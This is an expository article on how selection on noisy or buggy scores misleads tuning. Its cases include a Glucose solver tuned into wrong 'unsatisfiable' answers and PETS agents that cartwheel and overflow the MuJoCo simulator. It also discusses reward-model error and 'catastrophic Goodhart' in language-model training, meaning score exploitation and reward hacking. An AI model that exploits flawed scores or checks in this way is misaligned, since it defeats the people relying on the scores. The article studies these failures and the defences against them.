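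All these methods need many candidates. Efron writes that empirical Bayes requires large numbers of parallel problems to be effective, and with few candidates the estimate of *t* is very noisy. Setting the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation does not avoid this problem. Wachslander, in *Analyzing and Correcting Biased Machine Learning-Based Tuning of Weight Shrinkage*, simulated this for combinations of forecasts, where the weights shrink toward equality. Cross-validation led to too much shrinkage in most settings, by an average of 18 percentage points in one of them.

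### When the correction changes the choice

If some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which candidate ranks first. Suppose filter A scores 0.80 with noise of 0.04, because the developer tested it on only about 130 messages, and filter B scores 0.76 with noise of 0.01, from about 2,100 messages. For A, the fraction is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0016) = 0.2, so its corrected score is 0.72. For B, the fraction is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.8, so its corrected score is 0.748. B now ranks first, though there is still about an 8% chance that A is the better filter.

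If the assumptions hold, choosing by corrected score maximizes the expected true value of the selected candidate. The correction matters whenever a search evaluates some candidates more than others, such as by stopping weak ones early or repeating only a few. The statistical model in Bayesian optimization also corrects scores, but it pulls each one toward those of similar configurations instead of the overall average. This may be why Lévesque got better results by choosing the winner with the search's model than by raw score.

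### Amazon's A/B tests

An A/B test shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Companies tend to launch the features whose measured effects exceed a threshold, then add up those effects to judge how much each product team has contributed. The total is too high for the same reason a winning score is. Kessler's proof of this builds on *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018), which deals with the total effect of features chosen through online experiments. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the bias persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited sample.

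Kessler applied the shrinkage formula to the tests Amazon ran in 2023, using a single measure of user engagement and assuming the same launch rule throughout. The corrected total benefit of the launched features was 41.3% of the raw total (95% interval 39.3% to 43.4%), so more than half of the measured benefit was probably noise.

The correction also changed the ranking of the 12 product groups. One group's contribution fell from 0.030 to 0.006, while another's fell from 0.026 to 0.011, which put the second group ahead of the first. If the corrected figures are right, a company that assigned staff by the raw figures would have favoured the wrong group.

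The 0.413 figure was calculated from the model, not by measuring the launched features again, so it depends on the assumption that true effects are normally distributed. Kessler therefore simulated tests in which that assumption was wrong. The corrected total was still less biased than the raw total when the true effects had fatter tails than the model assumed. It did worse only when the true spread was more than twice what the model assumed, because the formula then shrank real successes too much.

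*Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, a short blog post prompted by related work at Airbnb, recommends a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects and their spread together. This is a more general form of shrinkage that can account for groups of tests with different averages or spreads.

A prior that looks neutral can be a bad one. In an example from van Hasselt, an analyst flips two fair coins twice each. The higher of the two observed rates of heads averages 0.688, well above the true rate of 0.5. A Bayesian who considers every bias equally likely for each coin does only slightly better, with an average estimate of 0.658 for the better coin. Under that prior, the better coin has an expected heads rate of two-thirds before any flips, so the estimate starts too high.

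### A bug that repeats

We now add filter C, which triggers a bug in the scoring script and scores 0.95 every time, with noise of only 0.005. The fraction is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.000025) = 0.94, so the corrected score is about 0.935. C wins easily, and the formula gives a narrow 95% range for its true value, from 0.926 to 0.945.

The error comes from the formula's assumption that only quality and noise can produce a high score. A repeatable score rules out noise, so the formula counts everything else as quality. Further evaluations of C would reduce *s* and move the corrected score even closer to 0.95.

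C's score also distorts the corrections for the other filters if the developer estimates *m* and *t* from the candidates' scores. One such score among 100 raises the estimate of *t* from 0.02 to about 0.032. Every score then shrinks less, so A's corrected score rises from 0.72 to 0.74 and C's from 0.935 to 0.944.

Tweedie's formula does no better. If buggy scores can fall anywhere, the histogram is nearly flat around 0.95, so its slope is about zero and the formula leaves the score unchanged. The result, 0.95, correctly predicts C's score in the next run of the same script, but not how well C sorts mail.

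To do better, the developer has to include flaws among the possible explanations. Suppose 1% of filters trigger a flaw, that a flawed score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that it reveals nothing about quality. Without a flaw, scores with C's noise would follow a normal distribution with mean 0.70 and standard deviation √(0.0004 + 0.000025) = 0.0206. A score of 0.95 is 12 standard deviations above that mean, where the density is about 2 × 10⁻³¹. The density of flawed scores is 1 everywhere. By Bayes' rule, the odds that C's score comes from a flaw are

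(0.01 × 1)/(0.99 × 2 × 10⁻³¹), or about 5 × 10²⁸ to 1

The conclusion would be the same even if the developer had believed flaws were a billion times rarer than correct scores. A flawed score carries no information about quality, so the best estimate for C is the group average.

| Filter | Score | Noise | Corrected for noise | Chance of a flaw | Corrected for noise and flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
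| A | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.720 | 1.4% | 0.720 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.748 | 2.0% | 0.747 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.935 | over 99.99% | 0.700 |

With this change, a higher score is evidence of a better filter only up to a point. For a filter with C's low noise, a flaw is the more likely explanation for a score above about 0.78.

This calculation catches only large errors. If a bug raised an average filter's score from 0.70 to 0.74, the calculation would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, and the filter would pass as a good one. The calculation also assumes that no filter could have a true value of 0.95. Suppose instead that one filter in a thousand is a breakthrough whose true value could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For any score far above the rest, the odds of a flaw against a breakthrough are then 10 to 1, the same as before the developer saw the score. More runs of the same evaluation would not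 change those odds. The developer can use statistics to choose which filter to inspect, but then has to read the scoring code, look at the filter's verdicts, or test it in some other way.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about when selecting on a score stops working. It treats the score as the true value plus an independent error, keeps only candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, and raises the threshold without limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

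As selection becomes more extreme, the average true value of the selected candidates can fall back to the average of the whole group. This happens if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Moderate selection can still help in this case, but extreme selection does no better than picking at random. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

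When true values and errors are both normal, a score far above average most likely combines a moderately high true value with a moderately large error. By the shrinkage formula, the true value accounts on average for *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²) of the excess, however high the score is. When the errors are heavy-tailed, such a score is far more likely to come from one huge error than from a fairly high true value and a fairly large error together. The error then accounts for almost all the excess, and the candidate is probably ordinary.

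Errors in accuracy are bounded, but Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded error as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

They mainly study training language models with a reward model, a model that scores answers in place of human raters. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting point, partly to limit the damage from errors in the reward. This penalty is not enough when the errors are heavy-tailed, because there are always models that get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting point, and these models may be no more useful than the original.

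Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. One rated 30,000 random strings, and the other rated both random strings and 16,000 samples from a language model. The rewards looked approximately normal in most tests, though one result for random strings was ambiguous. This suggests light-tailed errors, but the tests could have missed very rare errors. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually made the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors in the reward depend on answer quality, which breaks the independence assumption.

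Even when noise has light tails, stricter selection may not keep raising the expected true value if the amount of noise depends on a candidate's true value. In one example, true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the mean have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have exact scores. Scores are correct on average at every true value. But the highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy candidates near the mean, so stricter selection can't push the expected true value above 1.

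### Using separate data to value the winner

Instead of modelling the true values, a developer can use different data to choose the winner and to estimate how good it is. Nested cross-validation does this for a whole search:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other four parts, including its own cross-validation.
3. Train the winning configuration on those four parts and score it on the part set aside.
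4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average the five scores.

The five searches may choose five different configurations, so the average describes the search procedure more than it describes any one model. It corrects the performance estimate but does not improve the choice of model, and it takes about five times as much computation as one search.

In Varma and Simon's artificial problem, the true error was 50%, but nested cross-validation estimated it at 54.2%. They attributed the excess to the smaller training sets. Van Hasselt attributes it to a general bias in cross-validation, which sometimes chooses a worse configuration and so underestimates the performance of the best one. That bias is real, but it doesn't seem to explain this result. If every configuration performed at chance, none was worse than another, and van Hasselt's theorem gives a bias of zero when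 all candidates are equal.

The simplest case that van Hasselt analyses is often called the double estimator. The developer splits each candidate's evaluations into two halves, picks the best candidate on the first half, and takes its score from the second. The developer then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. Each score is right on average for the candidate chosen, but that candidate is not always the best one. On average, the method therefore underestimates the best true value or at most matches it, while the raw maximum is biased upward.

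Van Hasselt compared the two approaches on simulated internet advertisements. With 1,000 ads that all had a true click rate of 50%, each shown to 100 visitors, the highest observed rate was too high by more than 15 percentage points, while cross-validation was right on average. The highest observed rate was the most accurate method tested with 30 ads whose true rates ranged from 2% to 5%, each shown to 10,000 visitors, but the least accurate with 3,000 such ads and 100 visitors each.

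No estimator of the best true value is unbiased in every case, even for two candidates with normal noise. Van Hasselt suggests computing both estimates and trusting them more when they are close. The direction of the error can matter more than its size. For example, a developer who wants to know whether tuning can beat the current model might prefer an estimate that is too low on average, because a win is then more convincing.

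*A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2009) offers a correction that needs almost no extra computation, because it uses the errors that cross-validation has already measured for every configuration on each fold. For each fold, the developer subtracts the lowest error of any configuration from the overall winner's error. The average of these differences estimates the selection bias, and the developer adds it to the winner's average error. For example, if the winner's error averages 0.20 across folds and the lowest errors average 0.17, the corrected error is 0.23.

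The correction can be too big because the differences come from selecting on one small part, where noise is larger than in the full average. If all configurations are equally good and the noise is independent, the correction averages √*K* − 1 times the true bias for *K* parts, which is about 1.2 times with five parts and 2.2 times with ten. Van Hasselt notes that the corrected estimate usually varies more than the original, and cites comparisons in which nested cross-validation was typically more accurate.

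To estimate the bias with a bootstrap, the developer draws many new samples from the existing results, picks the winner in each, and measures how far that winner's new score exceeds its score in the original data. The developer then subtracts the average excess from the original winner's score. *Valuing Winners* explains that the standard bootstrap is unreliable when the top candidates are tied, which is when the bias is greatest. Modified versions can handle ties, but their results depend on settings that are hard to choose.

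The same paper compared these corrections in 20,000 simulated experiments per setting, each with two options and 20 to 100 participants. Cross-fitting, which averages over swapped halves of the data as the double estimator does, gave the least biased estimate of the winner's own value when the options were equal or similar. When one option was much better, the uncorrected score did best. The paper also recommended using the uncorrected score to choose an option, since splitting the data leaves less of it for the choice. Corrections usually make an estimate more variable, so a company may no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats its current product.

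None of these methods would lower filter C's score much, because the bug affects every part of the data.

### Running the leading candidates again

A developer can also reduce noise by evaluating the leading candidates again. Evaluating filter A sixteen times in total would reduce its noise from 0.04 to 0.01, the same as B's. Unlike nested cross-validation, this can improve the choice as well as the estimate. If the developer keeps the first scores in the average, some of the original luck remains. Choosing the best of the new averages also creates a smaller optimizer's curse, so shrinkage still applies.

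Repetition is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and the same configuration can give very different results from one training run to the next. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (Che, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) presents ERAHBO, a method that decides during the search how often to repeat each configuration. To find configurations with a high average result and little variation between runs, it maximizes the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

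ERAHBO fits one statistical model to the averages and another to the variances. Each configuration gets at least two training runs. After each further run, the method compares an optimistic estimate of the configuration's objective with a pessimistic estimate for the best earlier configuration. If the optimistic estimate is no higher, the method moves on to another configuration. Otherwise it repeats the current one, up to 20 runs.

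Che and colleagues tested ERAHBO on 19 combinations of learning algorithm and task, using stored results for 512 configurations with 50 runs each. They compared it with an earlier method that repeats every configuration a fixed number of times, either 2 or 20. ERAHBO beat both versions on 7 of the 19 combinations and at least one of them on 16. On the 12 combinations where every method halved its initial shortfall from the best configuration, ERAHBO needed an average of 108 training runs to do so, against 139 with 2 repeats and 133 with 20. The version with 2 repeats was faster at cutting the shortfall to a quarter, taking 148 runs against ERAHBO's 194, but it tended to end with worse configurations. ERAHBO did poorly on some tasks with very few good configurations because, without a strong one to compare against, it spent too many runs repeating configurations instead of trying new ones.

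These rules would favor a reproducible bug. A configuration that reliably gets an inflated score has a high average and little variance, so it avoids most of the penalty given to a sound but erratic configuration. Its score would also become the standard for later configurations. If that score is high enough, even the optimistic estimates for sound configurations fall below it, and the search drops each of them after two runs.

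## A solver tuned into giving wrong answers

In 2012, researchers were tuning a program that solves logic problems, and the fastest configuration, which their search selected, turned out to give some wrong answers. The hypothetical Filter C has the same kind of fault.

### Tuning a SAT solver

A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula is usually a list of clauses that must all hold. For example, "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" all hold when x and y are both true, so a formula with these clauses is satisfiable. Adding "not x or not y" makes it unsatisfiable, because each of the four combinations of values breaks one clause. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify chips and software. They often write a formula that is satisfiable only if the design can fail, so a false answer of "unsatisfiable" hides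 a defect.

A solver's speed depends heavily on its settings, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. Riss, a leading solver, has 214 parameters and about 10⁸⁶ configurations. Developers therefore use a configurator, a program that runs the solver on sample problems under many configurations and keeps the best. One well-known configurator is SMAC, the forerunner of the SMAC3 program in the overtuning comparison. SMAC uses a form of Bayesian optimization. It predicts running times with a random forest (a set of decision trees whose predictions it averages) and compares each new configuration, on one or more problems, with the best found so far (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2015, *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)*).

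Some runs might never finish, so the configurator stops any run that reaches a cutoff time. The usual score is the penalized average runtime, or PAR10, which averages the running times and counts each timeout as ten times the cutoff. With a cutoff of 300 seconds, a timeout counts as 3,000 seconds. Lower scores are better, and the score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

### A record that came from a bug

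Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, describe tuning Glucose, a leading solver, to minimize its running time. They quickly found a configuration that seemed to set a new record on industrial problems from the SAT Challenge 2012, a solver competition. After checking with Glucose's developers, they learned that the configuration triggered a bug that made Glucose report some satisfiable problems as unsatisfiable. The developers then fixed the bug.

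To reconstruct the case, they ran SMAC 12 times on version 2.1 of Glucose, again accepting every answer during the search. They then used a separate set of test problems to score each successive best configuration in two ways. The first score counted every answer from Glucose as correct. The second gave a configuration the worst possible score, 3,000, if it got even one test problem wrong. After 300 to 3,000 seconds of search, SMAC moved to configurations with better first scores, while the second score rose to 3,000. These scores are medians across the 12 searches, so at least half of the searches must have ended up with a faulty configuration.

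The penalty exaggerates the contrast, because a configuration with one wrong answer gets the same score as one with a hundred. But the penalty matches how the field treats wrong answers. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, one wrong answer disqualifies a solver.

As with the faulty scoring script for spam filters, new test problems were not enough to reveal the bug, because the first scoring treated Glucose's answers as correct, just as the search had.

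Solvers often reach wrong answers quickly. To establish that a formula is unsatisfiable, a solver has to rule out every assignment. It saves time by deriving new clauses from the existing ones, since each new clause can rule out many assignments at once. If a bug produces a clause that doesn't follow from the others, the solver may also rule out correct solutions and run out of possibilities sooner. Eggensperger and colleagues found that bugs behind wrong answers often create such shortcuts, at least on problems as hard as SAT.

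The scoring rule increases the benefit of these shortcuts. If a sound configuration times out on one hard, satisfiable problem in a set of 100, a faulty one that reports "unsatisfiable" after 10 seconds improves the average by almost 30 seconds. The bug improves the score most on the hardest problems, so a search that minimizes running time will tend to find it.

### Faults in the harness

Configurators usually run a solver through a wrapper, a script that starts the solver, stops it at the cutoff and passes back the result. Faults in the wrapper can skew the search even when the solver works correctly.

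If the wrapper records only how long the solver ran, a crash after a tenth of a second looks like an excellent result. According to Eggensperger and colleagues, the search will then typically choose a configuration that crashes quickly. Crashes do little harm if the wrapper gives them the worst possible score.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues made this mistake as recently as 2026, in *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*. They had language-model agents tune cvc5, which extends SAT solving to formulas with arithmetic and other kinds of data. At first, their score counted every run that ended before the cutoff, including crashes. An audit in the second week led them to count only actual answers.

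Solvers can also measure their own running times wrongly. Eggensperger and colleagues have seen negative times, including one close to negative infinity. A configurator that relies on such a measurement may never stop, presumably because its time budget never runs out.

Another fault makes the incumbent harder to replace. To save time, many configurators stop a new configuration once it has run longer than the incumbent did on the same problem. But some solvers round their time limit down to a whole number of seconds. If the incumbent solved a problem in less than a second, every challenger gets a limit of zero and fails on that problem, however good it is. This fault affects every candidate except the incumbent, unlike a rare bug that lowers scores.

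The length of a file name can change a solver's running time. During SMAC's early development, its developers used the same wrapper for SMAC and an older configurator, ParamILS, but gave one the full path to each problem file and the other a relative path. This reproducibly changed running times by up to 20%, even though the number of search steps stayed the same. The solver kept its command line in memory, so a longer path affected how well it used the processor's cache.

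Wrapper errors also distorted a comparison of SMAC with GGA++, a configurator that evolves a population of configurations. In 2015, Ansótegui and colleagues reported that SMAC performed poorly. Eggensperger and colleagues later found two errors in their wrapper, neither of which affected GGA++. When a run reached its time limit, the wrapper stopped the shell that had launched the solver but left the solver running, sometimes for days. These unfinished runs accumulated and slowed the machine. A typo also made the wrapper count every successful Glucose run on an unsatisfiable problem as a timeout, and about half the problems were unsatisfiable.

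To measure the effect of the unfinished runs alone, they tuned another solver, CryptoMiniSat, with a correct wrapper and with a broken one. They ran SMAC 80 times with each wrapper, spreading the runs over five 16-core machines. Tuning went equally well with both wrappers until leftover processes overloaded the machines. With the broken wrapper, the runs on only one machine ended at the two-day limit. A day later, three of the other machines were still frozen and the fourth was unreachable.

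This experiment does not show which configurator would have won a fair comparison, and Hutter had helped create SMAC. Still, the typo alone caused SMAC to receive false results for about half the problems. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend using the same wrapper for every configurator in a comparison, so that any remaining bug affects them all, and they published one.

### Random seeds and swapped configurations

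Many solvers make random choices, and researchers often fix the random seed, the number that determines those choices, to make results repeatable. A configuration's score then depends partly on its luck with that seed. As with a fixed validation set, this luck is the same on every rerun, and only new seeds remove it.

Eggensperger and colleagues tested this on Saps, a solver that starts from a random assignment and improves it step by step. They tuned it on a single problem, so only the seeds differed between tuning and testing. They measured performance by the average number of search steps. SMAC scored each configuration on a fixed set of 1, 10 or 100 seeds, or used its standard method, which gives more seeds to promising configurations. They ran each version of SMAC 10 times and tested the configurations it chose on 1,000 new seeds.

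With one seed, SMAC improved fastest and reached the best score during tuning, but the advantage did not carry over to new seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, SMAC improved more slowly but found configurations that did better on new seeds. The standard method was fast and gave the best test results.

A bug in parallel code can cause a less regular error. In *Investigating Hyperparameter Optimization and Transferability for ES-HyperNEAT* (2024, reissued with minor corrections in 2026), Claret, Cotofrei and colleagues tuned a method that evolves the structure and connection strengths of neural networks, which had to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They searched over 3 billion possible configurations using a form of Bayesian optimization, with a limit of 78 days, and completed 2,013 trials.

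During the experiments, the researchers found that their code had occasionally swapped configurations between trials running at the same time. Some scores came partly from a different configuration than the one recorded, and the search had used those scores to select the next configurations.

Repeating the search would have required too many resources, so the researchers fixed the code and spent 15 days re-evaluating configurations from the original search. They report re-evaluating 885 configurations, but in their detailed account they selected 271 and completed 199, each with at least three runs, so 885 is probably the number of runs. Of the 199, 72 exceeded 22% accuracy, the best result from a corrected random search of 292 trials. The original search evidently found some good configurations despite the bug, but this check can't show what the search would have found without the bug.

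The paper's highest accuracy, 29%, is misleading for a different reason. It is the best of repeated runs that averaged 20.95%. Each run was scored on only 200 images, so randomly choosing the images would by itself give the scores a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

The bug changed some of the paper's comparisons. On four simple logic tasks, it raised the average result of random search by about 9 to 17 points. With the bug, settings transferred from the digit task were no better than random search on three of the four tasks. After the fix, they were significantly better on all four, even though their own results fell slightly. On the digit task, the bug made no significant difference to random search, probably because most random configurations did no better than guessing.

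### Checking answers during the search

Eggensperger and colleagues recommend checking the solver's answers throughout the search and heavily penalizing wrong answers and crashes. They also suggest first looking for faulty combinations of settings with a bug-finding tool, if there is enough computing time, and repairing or excluding any it finds.

An answer of "satisfiable" is easy to check because the solver outputs an assignment, which a small separate program can substitute into the formula. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that an answer of "unsatisfiable" leaves nothing to inspect unless the solver also produces a proof. In the common formats, a proof is a list of derived clauses that ends in a contradiction, and a checker tests each step. For the unsatisfiable formula above, the first step derives "x", because if x were false, the first clause would require y to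 be true and the second would require it to be false. With x true, the third and fourth clauses conflict in the same way, which gives the contradiction that completes the proof.

Checking only satisfying assignments would have missed the Glucose bug, because all the wrong answers it caused were claims of unsatisfiability. The 2013 Configurable SAT Solver Challenge, in which Hutter and colleagues automatically tuned each entry before ranking it, could miss such errors on instances with no known answer. Its harness checked satisfying assignments and compared answers with the known ones where these existed, but it didn't require proofs of unsatisfiability. It counted any errors it detected as timeouts.

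An experimental solver called Riss3gExt passed all these checks. It left 82 industrial problems unsolved, compared with 115 for the solver Lingeling. On specially constructed problems, it left 44 unsolved, compared with 96 for Clasp. It would have won both tracks, but it was ineligible because its source code was closed. After the competition, its developer found a bug that made it report some satisfiable problems as unsatisfiable. Hutter and colleagues had never seen it give a wrong answer on a test problem with a known solution, so it is unclear whether the bug contributed to its results.

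Later searches have checked both kinds of answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, had language-model agents rewrite entire SAT solvers over 70 cycles. Each new version first had to pass a test on 115 easy formulas. It was then run on a larger set of problems, where separate programs checked its assignments and proofs. Only versions that passed received a performance score. Eleven versions crashed on some problems, and 4 failed checks of their answers or proofs. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems.

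Wang and colleagues began checking satisfying assignments two weeks into their nine-week search. They scored configurations separately for 13 groups of problems, and a new configuration could replace the incumbent for a group only if every satisfying assignment it produced passed the check. A valid configuration could also replace an invalid incumbent even if it solved fewer problems. This is stricter than counting a wrong answer as a timeout, which would let a configuration with a few wrong answers win by being fast on everything else. The checks caught 6,661 runs with wrong assignments across 111 rounds of measurement, and the search never accepted a configuration for a group in which it had produced one.

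These checks could not protect the search from noise. The harness compared each new configuration with the incumbent's recorded score, which could be inflated by luck. In one group, an agent noticed that the incumbent's record of 3,396 solved problems was the highest of ten runs of equivalent configurations. Those runs averaged 3,386, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. By the optimizer's curse, the best of ten such runs should be about 8 above the average, so a record 10 above it is unremarkable. But the rule didn't change, and any better configuration still had to beat that lucky score. Of 57 changes the search accepted in its last phase, only one passed a statistical test for a real improvement, even before correcting for the number of tests.

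### What checking costs and misses

Checking an assignment takes little time, but checking a proof can take much longer than finding it. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) examined MaxSAT, a harder relative of SAT in which the solver must find the best assignment instead of any valid one. Writing the proofs added a median of 19% to solving time, but checking them took a median of 43 times as long as solving. The checker ran out of time or memory on 210 of 695 proofs.

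The slowdown can be much smaller for ordinary SAT. According to SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), a news post from a research group, a checker that works alongside a parallel solver can be formally verified (mathematically proved correct) while adding less than 20% to running time compared with an unverified checker of the same kind.

Checking proofs only for configurations about to become the incumbent would save time, but in a guided search the unchecked scores would still enter the statistical model and could steer later trials toward a bug. The SAT Competition instead makes checkability part of the score. Its main track requires evidence for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers (*Competition Tracks*), and a problem counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*).

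Strict checking also rejects some sound candidates and slows the search. Yu and colleagues accept these drawbacks because an unsound solver is worse than a slow one. In Wang and colleagues' final evaluation, the checker could not verify 997 assignments, usually because the assignments left out required values. The original cvc5 had the same problem on 968 of those formulas, so most of the failures did not come from the tuning.

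A check can only catch wrong answers on the problems that the search runs. Wang and colleagues removed three options for correctness reasons before their final evaluation, which suggests that checking during the search had not caught every fault. After that, they found no wrong answers on 78,844 competition problems, though these included training problems. That competition track rewards only satisfiable answers, so the result is no evidence about false claims of unsatisfiability.

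The checker can also be wrong. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a search that rejects any solver version whose proofs fail in drat-trim, a widely used checker. Philipp has since found defects in drat-trim and two other checkers that could make them accept invalid proofs. For such a defect to hide a wrong answer, the faulty solver would also have to produce an invalid proof of just the right form, which is much less likely than a wrong answer alone. Philipp's own system uses formally verified checkers, usually two for each proof format, but it still relies on some unverified parts, such as the code that reads the input files.

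## Hyperparameter search that broke a robot simulator

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether automatic tuning could beat a human expert at configuring a robot-control algorithm. On one task, automatic tuning won by so much that some of the simulated robots moved too fast for the simulator, which failed with an error. This bug was in the software that produced the scores, whereas the Glucose bug was in the program being tuned.

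### The task and the algorithm

The task was HalfCheetah, a standard test for reinforcement learning that runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the task's page in a software library, the robot is a two-dimensional figure with nine body parts, and the algorithm moves it by applying torque to six joints. The goal is to run forward as fast as possible. At each step,

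**reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques)**

An episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each and continues even if the robot falls over. Torques range from −1 to 1, so the penalty is at most 0.6 per step. The return, the total reward for an episode, is therefore roughly 1,000 times the robot's average speed in metres per second.

Zhang and colleagues tuned PETS, an algorithm from 2018 that learns to predict how the robot will move and plans with those predictions. After a first episode of random actions, each trial goes as follows:

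1. PETS trains several neural networks on all the data collected so far. Given the robot's current state and an action, they predict its next state.
2. At each step of a new episode, PETS draws a few hundred random sequences of actions and uses the networks to predict the reward from each.
3. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this several times.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, and PETS plans again from the new state.
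5. PETS adds the episode to its data.

Three of the hyperparameters, including the learning rate, control how the networks train. Another five control the planner, including how many steps ahead it looks. Zhang and colleagues mostly tuned one group at a time, keeping the other at the values an expert had chosen for the original PETS paper.

### Four search methods

Each search on HalfCheetah had a budget of about 12,000 trials, which Zhang and colleagues spent in four ways:

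- **Random search** ran 40 random configurations for 300 trials each.
- **Hyperband** started with many random configurations, stopped the weaker ones early, and gave the rest more trials.
- **Population-based training** used 40 agents and replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth every five trials. Three-quarters of the copies got slightly altered hyperparameters, and the rest got new random ones.
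- **Population-based training with backtracking** also stored the best agents from any earlier point in the search. It periodically used them to replace agents that were doing badly.

All four methods scored an agent by its average return over its three latest trials. Averaging over fewer trials would have favoured erratic agents that got lucky, while averaging over many more would have made it take longer to identify good ones.

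The networks' prediction accuracy would have been a poor substitute for this score. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained 40 agents that differed only in how far ahead they planned. The five with the lowest returns predicted their own recent movements better than the five with the highest returns. The low-scoring agents kept falling over, and their networks had overfitted to that narrow range of behaviour.

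### Cartwheels at 180 kilometres an hour

The best settings from the search achieved about ten times the return of the expert's settings on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they achieved 1.5 to 2 times the return, and on simpler tasks the gain was smaller.

Some of the HalfCheetah agents had learned to cartwheel continuously, which let them move far faster than by running. Agents that ran typically had returns of around 10,000, or about 10 metres per second. In the search over network-training settings, the top five agents under population-based training averaged returns of around 50,000, which by the reward formula is about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour.

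Some agents went faster still, until the numbers in the simulation overflowed. A blog post about the same work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), includes an example of the resulting warning, for an invalid or huge acceleration about 40 seconds into the 50-second episode. The affected agents stopped training, and Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a search's results once this had happened to a third of its agents.

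Unlike the overflow, the cartwheel is legitimate under the reward, which counts forward speed and effort but not posture. If the researchers wanted the robot to run, they left out a check, such as a penalty for turning over or a rule that ended the episode when the robot fell.

The overflow is a fault in the simulator, so changing the reward would not fix it. Using a smaller time step or rejecting any episode with impossible speeds might help, but neither would stop an agent from cartwheeling at a speed the simulator could handle.

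The overflow earned no reward itself, but it casts doubt on scores just below the point of overflow. MuJoCo updates this robot's motion every 0.01 seconds, so at 50 metres per second the robot travels half a metre between updates. A cartwheeling robot also turns a long way in that time, so the simulated contact between its limbs and the ground is probably inaccurate. Some of the 50,000 may come from simulation errors, even in episodes that finished normally.

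### Copying and backtracking

The search method affected how many agents cartwheeled. In the planner search, a few agents under population-based training learned to cartwheel, and their high scores made the search likely to copy them. With backtracking, almost the whole population learned to run fast instead, and most agents ended with returns of around 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how an agent learns to cartwheel. It first has to stumble or fall, which lowers its score, and only later discovers how to turn the fall into a roll. Backtracking tended to replace such an agent with an earlier one that ran well. Ordinary population-based training also removes weak agents, but it compares them only with the current population, so a stumbling agent has a better chance of surviving.

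Once an agent can cartwheel, copying can spread the gait quickly. Suppose one of the 40 agents has learned it and ranks in the top eight. Each round, the search fills eight places with random picks from the top eight, so on average one of the copies is a cartwheeler. The number of cartwheelers doubles to two, four and then eight. After that, every copy is a cartwheeler, and the number grows by eight per round. If every copy kept the gait, all 40 agents would have it after seven rounds, only 35 of the 300 trials. In the actual planner search, the gait spread less reliably, and only a few agents mastered it.

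When Zhang and colleagues copied an agent's networks but not the data it had collected, the average return of the top five fell by 25% in the planner search and by 75% in the network-training search.

Backtracking is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Most agents in the random search over planner settings also ended near 10,000, even though random search has no backtracking. The results chart for the network-training search marks four broken simulations, probably one per method, so backtracking doesn't seem to have prevented the overflow there. The simulator also broke when Zhang and colleagues tuned all eight hyperparameters together, in a test where random search did better than population-based training.

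Backtracking would be an unreliable defence in any case. It penalises any temporary drop in score, so it works against even good behaviours if an agent's score must fall while it learns them. It offers no protection against an exploit that raises the score from the start. And if a cartwheeling agent got into the store of best agents, backtracking would help to spread it.

### Schedules that worked only once

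Population-based training produces both a trained agent and the schedule of settings used to train it. Zhang and colleagues took the best schedule or fixed configuration from each method and used it to train new agents from scratch with five random seeds.

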